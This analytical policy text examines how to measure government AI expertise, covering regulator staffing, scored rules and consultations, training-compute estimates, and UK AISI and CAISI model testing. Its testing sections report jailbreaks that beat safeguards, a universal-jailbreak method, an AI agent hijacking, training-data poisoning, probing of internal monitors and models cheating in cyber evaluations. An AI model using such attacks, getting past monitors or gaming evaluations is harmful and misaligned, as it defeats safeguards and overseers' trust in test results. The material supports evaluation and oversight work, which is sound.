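Ministers offered regulators £10 million in 2024 for research and practical tools, so the sum can't be converted into a number of experts. For scale, UK AISI spends that much in about eight weeks. If the regulators had spent it all on salaries of £135,000, the top of UK AISI's range for a senior technical post, they could have employed 74 people for one year, not counting pensions and taxes. That would be about 18 people for each of the four large regulators that work together on digital matters, and none for the others. One year's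 funding would also be of limited use to a regulator that needed to keep the same people the year after.

Comparing the 2022 interviews with regulators' later published accounts of their AI skills would probably exaggerate the improvement, even if everyone was honest. In the interviews, staff described their organisations' weaknesses to researchers who wanted to help fix them. A regulator that publishes an account of its skills wants companies and ministers to believe that it is ready.

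It would be better to ask each regulator how many people it employed in 2022 and in 2026 who could assess an AI system built by somebody else. This wording excludes data scientists who do a regulator's own work, such as those in the competition authority's data unit, because counting them would make the 2022 baseline too high. The regulators could also report how often those people had worked on a real case, because a regulator with five specialists who had examined ten products might be more competent than one with twenty who had mostly written guidance.

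### California and New York

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI that apply to large developers. A count for these states would cover the people in the offices that enforce the laws, such as the California attorney general's office, and any technical staff those offices can call on.

California's best-known source of AI expertise was temporary. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to advise the state on governing generative AI. This led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Its 23 contributors came from universities and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and another 24 people reviewed the draft. They included leading AI researchers.

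Few governments could employ such a group, and the state got the group's advice without matching the salaries of AI companies. But the contributors worked in a personal capacity, and their task ended with the report. Five worked at the University of California, Berkeley, a public university, so a careless count of state employees would include them as government experts.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their models and others check it. The checking requires expertise long after the law has passed. California could hire outside evaluators for a particular case, but it would first need an official who could spot a problem in a company's safety report.

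## How to judge the technical quality of rules and consultations

A technical rule is better evidence of what officials can do than a staff list, which shows who could write a sound one, because anyone can check whether the rule's terms are clear and its numbers make sense. Consultations also help, because successive drafts show which mistakes officials noticed and fixed. But a text may be good because of people outside government, so a researcher also has to find out who wrote it.

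### A scoring guide for rules

Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) developed a method for comparing the AI policies of seven countries and the EU in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. They score each criterion against written descriptions of what earns each score, and cite the provision that supports each score. They also record a cutoff date and any missing evidence. The method assesses policies as written and does not estimate whether they work.

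The guide below uses the same approach for a narrower purpose, the technical quality of a single rule.

| Criterion | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the regulated quantity | unusable | clear in ordinary cases | clear in hard cases too, such as a model built from another model |
| Measurement | no known method | a method exists, but not in the rule | the rule includes a method and a margin of error |
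| Justification of the threshold | no reason given | a reason with little evidence | evidence that the number suits the purpose |
| Updating | no procedure | regular review or recommendations | a named body can change the number and the kind of measure |
| Correction of errors | known errors remain | partial or unfinished correction | full correction, with a technical reason |

Two people should score each rule separately and compare results. At least one of them should know how companies train models, because a definition can sound precise and still be useless to an engineer. The 2023 US executive order on AI, for example, covered "dual-use foundation models". Part of the definition was easy to apply, such as the requirement that a model have at least tens of billions of parameters. The rest was harder to apply because it depended on "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious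 risk" to security or public health.

Schuett, Williams and colleagues, who work mainly at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, wrote *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They estimated that at least 180 publicly released models met the easy part of the definition of a dual-use foundation model. They thought that few of these models, if any, posed serious risks, but that other people might disagree and companies might be overly cautious as a result. They suggested naming some models that were clearly covered, such as any trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

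### Calculating training compute

That suggestion relies on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from, often parts of words. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter, for a total of about six.

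Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, so the EU presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. But it is well below 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in both the 2023 US order and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

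The formula is easy to misuse. V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The calculation should use only the active parameters, because the others require no arithmetic for that token. This gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Using all the parameters would wrongly give 6.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>, far above it.

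A second estimate can be calculated from the hardware. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours of chip time for V3, as Prabhakar and colleagues note. Each chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training. If the chips averaged a third of that speed, they did about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in total, which matches the lower figure.

An official who didn't know how V3 works could overestimate its training compute eighteenfold and wrongly conclude that it exceeds the EU threshold. A researcher could test an agency's staff by giving them the published details of five models and asking them to estimate the training compute for each.

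### Compute as a proxy for risk

Lawmakers care about dangerous abilities and widespread harm, and they use compute as a proxy for both. The main argument for this is that a company can estimate compute before training starts, and usually does so for its own budget. It can't measure a model's abilities until the model exists, or count its users until after release, so a threshold based on either would come too late for any duty that applies during training.

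Outsiders may also be able to check a company's figure for computing use, because data centre operators know roughly how much each customer used. Bommasani and colleagues consider such checks important. They cite an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide whether the rules applied to them, after which "null compliance" was widespread.

However, compute is only loosely related to risk. It doesn't reflect how many people use a model or what they use it for, and video and text models need very different amounts of compute. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that required 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2024 would require only 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 2026. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it once covered.

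Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, make training compute an even weaker proxy for capability. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 405 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP to write 100 tokens and 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> to write 10,000. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one can't, but the model's training compute is the same either way. Developers also use extra computing to train models to reason, and whether that counts as training compute depends on the rule's wording.

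Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, causes a different problem. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by Llama 3.1. Training takes 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and generating the tokens takes 0.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total is about a quarter of the EU threshold, even though the small model may have acquired some of the large one's most worrying abilities. Including the computing Meta used to train Llama would raise the total to about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but counting this way would also put many harmless small models over the threshold.

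Supporters of compute thresholds reply that compute only needs to be good enough for a first check. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that, if governments use compute at all, it may work best as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply and helps them choose which companies to scrutinize more closely. A false alarm then does little harm. If the filter misses a model in the EU, the Commission can consider other evidence, such as the model's test results or number of business users, and the Scientific Panel can alert the Commission to the model.

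This answers the objection about distillation well, but only if someone notices the model. The second route needs people who follow new models closely, whereas the compute threshold appeals partly because officials can apply it without such expertise. Compute is therefore a reasonable first filter but a poor sole test, and regulators with few experts are likely to rely on it most.

### Scoring four texts

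The table applies the guide to the published versions of four texts. For the EU's Code of Practice, it covers only the safety and security chapter. The scores are judgements, and another reader might change several of them by a point.

| Text | Definition | Measurement | Justification | Updating | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| EU guidelines for general-purpose models, 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
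| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | unclear |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | too early |

The US order set training thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most models and 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. It did not explain either number or specify whether later adjustments to a model counted. But someone had evidently checked that the main threshold was similar in scale to the order's threshold for computing clusters, which was 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 12 days.

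The order told the commerce secretary to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, so it gets full marks for updating. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed raising the network speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The department had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

**The EU guidelines** are more precise about measurement than any other text in the table. They explain how to count training compute in hard cases, including some uses of synthetic data (training data generated by another model). They describe both the formula and the hardware method, and accept estimates with an error of up to 30 percent.

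They also set 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as the level above which a model that generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. The Commission related this to a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data, which by the formula would be about 17 trillion tokens. The consultation draft had proposed 10<sup>22</sup>, which implies only 1.7 trillion tokens. By 2025 developers were training many small models on far more than that, so the higher figure was an improvement.

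The one-third rule is less convincing. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1, that limit is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the company cannot find or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A company that could not find or estimate Llama's training compute would therefore face a limit about a quarter as high.

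The larger problem is that modifications that use little computing power can greatly improve a model. DeepSeek turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 with about 147,000 hours of chip time, roughly 5 percent of what V3 had taken. R1 was much better at mathematics and programming, yet a different company making the same change would have been far below the one-third limit. R1 had been public for six months when the guidelines appeared, so the Commission could have known about this weakness. In the rule's defence, it spares thousands of companies that make minor changes, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the test at first.

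The safety chapter of the Code of Practice names four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies must define and explain their own levels of risk based on their models' abilities, so two companies could choose different limits for the same ability. They must also review their approach at least once a year.

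The final chapter has 10 commitments, down from 16 in the third draft. A shorter text may be easier to follow, but readers can't tell from the count whether the drafters corrected any technical mistakes.

California's SB 53 defines training compute to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or give a method for estimating compute. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

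Bommasani and colleagues had advised the state against using compute alone, and against general measures of company size. They pointed out that a small company can build an influential model, as DeepSeek did. The legislature combined the two measures, which exempts small companies, including any that build a dangerous model before they earn much. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

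Adding up the scores would be misleading because some texts deal with harder problems than others. The guidelines score well partly because they cover counting operations, which is much easier than measuring danger, the aim of the Code of Practice. A regulator that wrote only about easy quantities could get a high total without showing much expertise. Outsiders also can't score a rule they can't read, such as the US government's classified threshold of 2026.

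### A scoring guide for consultations

Consultations provide evidence about officials' judgement that may not appear in the finished rule. A useful assessment would score how specific the questions were, who answered them, and what changed for a stated technical reason.

In a consultation, "Should the computing used to generate synthetic data count towards the threshold?" is a better question than "What are the risks of advanced AI?", which anyone could ask. The more specific question shows that officials have found a hard case and know they need help with it.

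The number of responses is a poor measure of their quality. About 1,000 people took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice, as Kroet reported, but most had probably never tested a frontier model. It is more useful to count the respondents who have trained or tested models, or who know a relevant field such as virology. It is also useful to record who employs them, because company experts often know the most about a proposal but also have the most to gain from weakening it.

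To score the changes, a researcher could list every specific technical request in a sample of responses. Two readers would mark each request as adopted, partly adopted or rejected, and note whether the agency gave a reason. Well-explained rejections should count in the agency's favour, because explaining why a suggestion is wrong usually takes expertise, and an agency could adopt every suggestion without any.

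The California report is a good example of an explained revision. Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 responses to their March 2025 draft, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final report summarised the criticisms, including many that its contributors disagreed with, and listed the changes to each section.

Some respondents called compute thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the report to dismiss them more firmly. All who discussed them accepted that they had significant flaws. The final version contained stronger criticism of relying on compute alone than the draft had, and added distillation and more efficient training methods to the discussion. Readers can see what changed and roughly why, but not who made each comment.

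### How NIST's guidance on misuse changed

The fullest American example is NIST's guidance on how developers should prevent people from misusing their models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, published the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024 and a second draft under the same title in January 2025. More than 70 experts from industry, academia and civil society had commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

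They included Schuett and colleagues, the software trade association SIIA, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that asked for a way to track misuse after release in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The table compares some of the requests with the second draft.

| Request | Second draft | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Stop basing decisions to release a model on risk thresholds alone (Schuett and colleagues) | Developers match a model's abilities to suitable safeguards | close |
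| Recommend physical security (Schuett and colleagues) | Physical security is part of planning | close |
| Advise developers to choose responsible providers of computing (Schuett and colleagues) | New advice for the providers themselves | partial |
| Label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance is lacking (SIIA) | A footnote concedes that some objectives may be beyond current science | partial |
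| Name models that are clearly covered (Schuett and colleagues) | Keeps the 2023 order's definition | none |

The first change is the most important. In the first draft, developers were to set a level of unacceptable risk for each kind of misuse, based on estimates of its impact. Nobody can yet estimate with much confidence how likely a model is to contribute to a harm such as a biological attack. Developers can more easily test what a model can do and then check whether its safeguards are adequate for those abilities. The revision was therefore closer to what developers could measure.

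Another revision made the advice on testing stricter, and whoever made it understood how a test can mislead. Red teams (testers who act as attackers) can't try to build a real weapon, so they attempt a safer substitute task. If the substitute is harder than the real task, their failure doesn't show that the model is safe. The first draft told developers to choose substitutes similar enough to support reliable conclusions, and to allow for any remaining gap when interpreting the results. The second also told them to ensure that the substitutes were at least as easy as the real task.

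Both drafts treated the amount of computing as a useful but imprecise guide to a model's abilities. A smaller edit in the second draft widened this from the computing used to "build" a model to the computing used to "build or run" it. The institute gave no reason, but the edit brought the guidance up to date, because between the two drafts OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, which performed better when it used more computing to answer.

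Even trivial mistakes can show how carefully officials checked the text. The first draft referred readers to Appendix A for a list of safeguards, but Appendix A was the glossary and the list was in Appendix B. The second draft corrected this, but both drafts cite a law on NIST's AI work as part of Title 14 of the US Code instead of Title 15. Such errors suggest hurried editing but aren't evidence of weak knowledge of AI.

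None of this proves that the comments caused the changes. NIST grouped its revisions by theme and gave general reasons for them, such as making the guidance easier to use, but did not link them to particular comments. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched the organisation's earlier advice, but others may have asked for the same changes.

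In an October 2024 memorandum, the president told the institute to issue guidance on testing these models and managing their risks. That instruction may explain the long new appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons better than any comment does.

The consultation scores well on its respondents, fairly well on the changes made, and poorly on explaining those changes. The second round also attracted specialist advice, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The round closed in March 2025, and NIST's list of its AI center's publications includes the second draft but no final version. Without one, readers cannot see what the institute learned from that round.

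### NIST's drafts in 2026

The center kept publishing technical guidance under its later names. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft on automated testing of language models. Four months later, Singapore AISI (2026) referred readers to the draft for advice on testing AI agents. This citation is a modest sign of quality, because another government's specialists could easily have ignored an unfinished American draft.

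In February 2026 NIST published a statistical method for analysing test results and illustrated it with data from 22 frontier models on three common tests. In many cases the method measured the uncertainty in a model's score more precisely than current techniques. Such a method is stronger evidence of technical skill than general guidance, because other statisticians can check it and repeat the analysis.

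The newest draft is about uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with a model than with the help they would have had anyway. NIST announced it on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and allowed 90 days for comments, until 22 February 2027. It is too early to score the consultation, but a researcher can save the draft now and list the points a good final version should make clear.

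Sample size should be one of those points. Suppose 20 percent of people can complete a laboratory task without a model and 30 percent can with one. A study needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A study with 30 in each group would probably find no significant difference, and a careless reader might conclude that the model was harmless. If commenters raise the issue and NIST responds with clear advice on sample sizes, that would be good evidence of technical judgement.

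### Who supplied the expertise

The Code of Practice shows why it matters who drafts a document. The Commission appointed 13 outside experts to lead the drafting, and for most of that time the EU AI Office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser. The code is therefore weak evidence that the office's own staff could have written it. The guidelines for general-purpose models are better evidence of what the Commission's officials can do because the Commission issued them under its own name, although outsiders may have influenced them during the consultation.

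Some of the same people also helped write or improve other governments' texts. Four of the 13 (Rishi Bommasani, Anka Reuel, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung) wrote or reviewed the California report. Anderljung was also one of the GovAI researchers who commented on NIST's first draft. Nitarshan Rajkumar, another of the 13, was the only frontier AI researcher in Britain's science department in June 2023. Anyone who treats good texts in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington as separate signs of growing expertise may be counting the same few people several times.

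California depended on outsiders too. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and academics provided much of the analysis available to legislators. Several commenters on the draft California report questioned the state's technical expertise, and a few doubted that it could oversee AI meaningfully. Even NIST may use outside help for some technical publications. A 2026 report on evaluating whether AI standards achieve their goals appeared in NIST's series for work done under grants and contracts.

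A public body that borrows outside experts may produce a better rule than one that writes everything itself. But after those experts leave, its officials have to respond if a company argues that its estimate of training compute is correct, or that its test was as easy as causing the real harm. To find out who supplied the expertise, a researcher could choose ten technical provisions in a rule and ask the agency who proposed each one, who checked it and who could revise it today. If the Commission's staff draft the next revision of the Code of Practice themselves, it will be a better test of their expertise than the original was.

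## What government testing of AI models has found

Test results are the most direct evidence of whether public bodies can judge AI systems for themselves, because officials can borrow the expertise to write a good rule, but testing a model requires someone to work with it. The results show clear growth at UK AISI, whose staff mostly used publicly known attacks on safeguards in 2024 and had invented a new one by early 2026. They show less about the American center, whose recent published evaluations are nearly all of Chinese models. The record also includes mistakes, some of which affected people outside the tests.

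### Who gives access, and on what terms

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave NIST, the institute's parent body, access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They did not make testing transparent to the public or cover the other frontier developers.

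In May 2026 the center, by then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as related research. The government had also renegotiated the two older agreements. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the new agreements that same month without explanation. The removal makes the terms harder to check.

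UK AISI can't compel a developer to hand over a model either. It describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary. It extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft partnership covers tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a separate route for models with strong hacking abilities. The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to share the model with other trusted partners. The order does not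 require developers to get a license or approval before releasing a model. NIST is only consulted, although its center has tested models since 2024.

| Arrangement | Can the developer refuse? | Depth of access | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | yes | major new models, before and after release | no published limit |
| US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 | yes | tests before and after release, related research | no published limit |
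| UK agreements | yes | sometimes unreleased models with safeguards off | varies |
| Executive Order 14409 | yes | covered models, with protection for company secrets | up to 30 days |

Refusing a formally voluntary test may still hurt a company. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Transformer. A company that fears the same treatment has a reason to cooperate.

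The depth of access varies more than the table shows. Testers with the shallowest access send requests and read the answers, as any customer could. Deeper access may include a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, or the company's own monitoring systems. Testers who have only a fully protected model can miss a dangerous ability, because the model may refuse a task it could do. OpenAI gave UK AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, and UK AISI has also tried to get past the internal monitors of frontier companies. Less public information is available about the depth of CAISI's access.

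The order's 30-day limit suits automated cyber tests much better than research on biological risks, which the order doesn't cover. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to break into UK AISI's hardest practice network, so 12 attempts in a row would take about eight days, and less if testers ran several at once. Researchers studying how much a model helps people with laboratory work could hardly recruit, train and observe hundreds of participants in a month.

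The order's larger weakness is that outsiders can't count its classified test as evidence that the government tests well unless someone independent checks it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. The secrecy is justified, since a published test could show attackers which abilities matter and let developers train their models to pass. Liu proposes keeping the tests secret but having federally funded research centers assess them. Centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. Cleared officials would still make the decision.

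### Four questions to ask about a result

A simple count of findings treats the rediscovery of a known flaw like the discovery of a new one. Four questions help to separate them:

- Did the government find something the developer had missed?
- Did the developer fix it?
- Could other people check the method?
- Would an outside evaluator have found it anyway?

Dates matter most for the first question. If the developer already knew about a flaw, the government's test only confirmed it. Confirmation has some value because the developer has a stake in the result and a government tester usually doesn't. But confirming a flaw takes less skill than discovering one.

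A flaw in a model's safeguards counts as fixed only if somebody repeats the attack afterwards and it fails. However, the developer may be unable to remove a dangerous ability without making the model worse at useful work. The developer can instead strengthen the safeguards, restrict who may use the model or delay its release.

Other researchers can check a testing method only if they have the tasks, the instructions given to the model, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. Governments have good reasons to withhold some of this, especially for biology tests, but they can still let a second government or a laboratory with security clearance repeat the test.

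What an outside evaluator would have found is harder to establish. The best evidence is what private evaluators reported about the same model at about the same time. If they had equal access and found the same thing, the government's test added little new knowledge, although it may still show that government staff are as good as those evaluators. It also matters whether the government had an advantage that others lacked, such as classified information. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that state-backed evaluators can use such information to assess risks to national security.

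### More than 30 models in two years

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) contains the broadest set of results, drawn from tests of more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. The institute used automatically graded questions, longer tasks such as writing laboratory protocols, and simulated environments in which a model acts on its own. It also employed experts to attack safeguards and studied how much models help people. Testers repeated each task ten times per model unless a chart's caption gave another number.

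In hacking tests, models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50 percent by late 2025. In 2025, UK AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which usually require a person to have more than ten years of experience. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months.

UK AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions and gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38 percent. The best models scored up to 60 percent higher in relative terms, or about 61 percent of the marks (0.38 × 1.6). A model could therefore beat the experts and still get many questions wrong.

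Answering questions is also very different from doing laboratory work. UK AISI partly addressed this gap by asking models to write protocols for experiments. In late 2024, testers first saw protocols that experts judged accurate, and later laboratory work showed that people could carry them out. Testing the protocols in a laboratory is a sign of competence, because a less careful team might have stopped at the experts' opinion.

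Most of these results describe models' abilities rather than flaws a developer could fix. Developers also run such tests themselves, but they can't easily apply the same private tests to their competitors' unreleased models over several years. Doing so is UK AISI's main contribution here. A private evaluator would have needed similar access to several companies to do the same.

The report is less useful for checking the institute's work. It shows broad trends and isn't meant to compare particular models or developers, so readers can't check its results against the figures in a system card. UK AISI also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, but it has released much of the supporting software, including tools for isolating AI agents, reading records of their actions and deciding when a test has run long enough.

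In July 2026, UK AISI published two reasons to doubt its own test results. It showed that raising the limit on an agent's computing use changes its measured ability, so earlier tests with low limits probably understated what models could do. It also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which could make models look more capable than they are. These errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Publishing them is good evidence of skill, because finding them required a close reading of the test records.

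### Weaknesses in safeguards

A joint British and American test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November 2024, gives a starting point for judging progress. According to the Center for AI Policy, the testers got past the model's safeguards in most cases by using jailbreaks that were already public. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model answer a request it should refuse. Anthropic could have tried the same prompts, as could anyone else once the model was on sale. The test was a useful independent check, but it did not require unusual expertise.

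By December 2025 UK AISI had found weaknesses in every system it had tested. That could mean its testers were excellent or the safeguards were poor, so the effort each attack took is more informative than the success rate. When UK AISI compared two models released six months apart, its experts needed 40 times as long to break the later model's safeguards against certain malicious requests. Testers who still succeed after such an improvement have probably become more skilled themselves.

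In February 2026 the institute announced an attack it had developed, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Universal jailbreaks work for many different requests. Inventing such a method is much stronger evidence of expertise than using a public one. Another project, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, suggested that corrupting a model by planting harmful examples in its training data may be easier than researchers had believed. Because Anthropic took part, that finding counts as a shared discovery rather than the government's alone.

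The clearest public example from the United States involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a web browser for its user. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in the product. CAISI's staff combined them with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A good security firm with the same access might also have found them, but it would have needed people who understood both ordinary software and AI agents.

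In the 2026 system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, Transformer found multiple vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI and none to CAISI. The credits are strong evidence that UK AISI can find vulnerabilities, because a developer gains little by exaggerating how many a government found in its product. The lack of credits is much weaker evidence that CAISI can't, since it had shown a year earlier that it could find serious flaws.

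The phrase "multiple vulnerabilities" is also too vague for comparing institutes, because one flaw that exposes every user's account matters more than ten prompts that each produce a mildly inappropriate answer. A researcher who uses system cards should record who found each flaw, how serious it was, whether the developer fixed it before release, and whether the finder then tested again.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

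CAISI's published evaluations are easier to examine, but they cover a narrow group of models. NIST lists work since 2025 on several models from three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Reports on Chinese models continued to appear after June 2026, when the administration is said to have stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. These companies release their models' weights (the trained parameters), so anyone with enough computing power can run them. The reports therefore show how well CAISI tests publicly available models, but not what it does with its special access to American ones.

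NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from late 2025, tested the Moonshot model on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. The model was the most capable Chinese one at its release but still behind the leading American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment, covered only hacking by Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026.

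Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes reported their results on 23 July, a week after the release and four days before that deadline. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, so test results are most useful to defenders if they arrive before then.

Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In another part of the assessment, testers gave models known software flaws and measured how far each model got in turning them into working attacks. The leading American models achieved full control in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder.

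The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that UK AISI built. An attacker needs 32 steps to take over the network, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts after testers gave it initial access, TechInformed reported. The network was deliberately vulnerable and had no active defenders.

The table compares this result with others on UK AISI's simulated networks. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval for each model's true success rate, calculated from the number of attempts.

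| Model | Network | Successes | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0 to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
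| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72 to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74 to 100% |

Ten attempts are too few to rank most of these models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 succeeded once and the April version of Mythos Preview three times, a difference that chance could easily explain. On the other task, the difference between none and 20 out of 41 is far too large to be chance. The network result alone might suggest that Kimi K3 was about three months behind the American models, but the other task shows a much wider gap.

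Other measures of the gap also depend on what testers choose to compare. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute describes this lag as time for defenders who can already use the best closed models to prepare.

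Outsiders can run Kimi K3 themselves, so they can check much of the assessment, but not all of its comparison with American models, which the institutes did not name. A private laboratory could probably have produced similar results, though perhaps not within a week and with the same unpublished tests. The assessment is therefore better evidence that the two governments can work together quickly than that they have knowledge that others lack.

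### A network that nobody designed to be broken

UK AISI published its most striking result on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is also a simulated company network, but it has stronger security than The Last Ones. Its designers left no weak path on purpose, so a model can get in only by finding a route they did not plan.

UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. UK AISI then tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched it.

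GPT-6.2 Astra broke in every time, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour UK AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

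The task was easier than a real attack because the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

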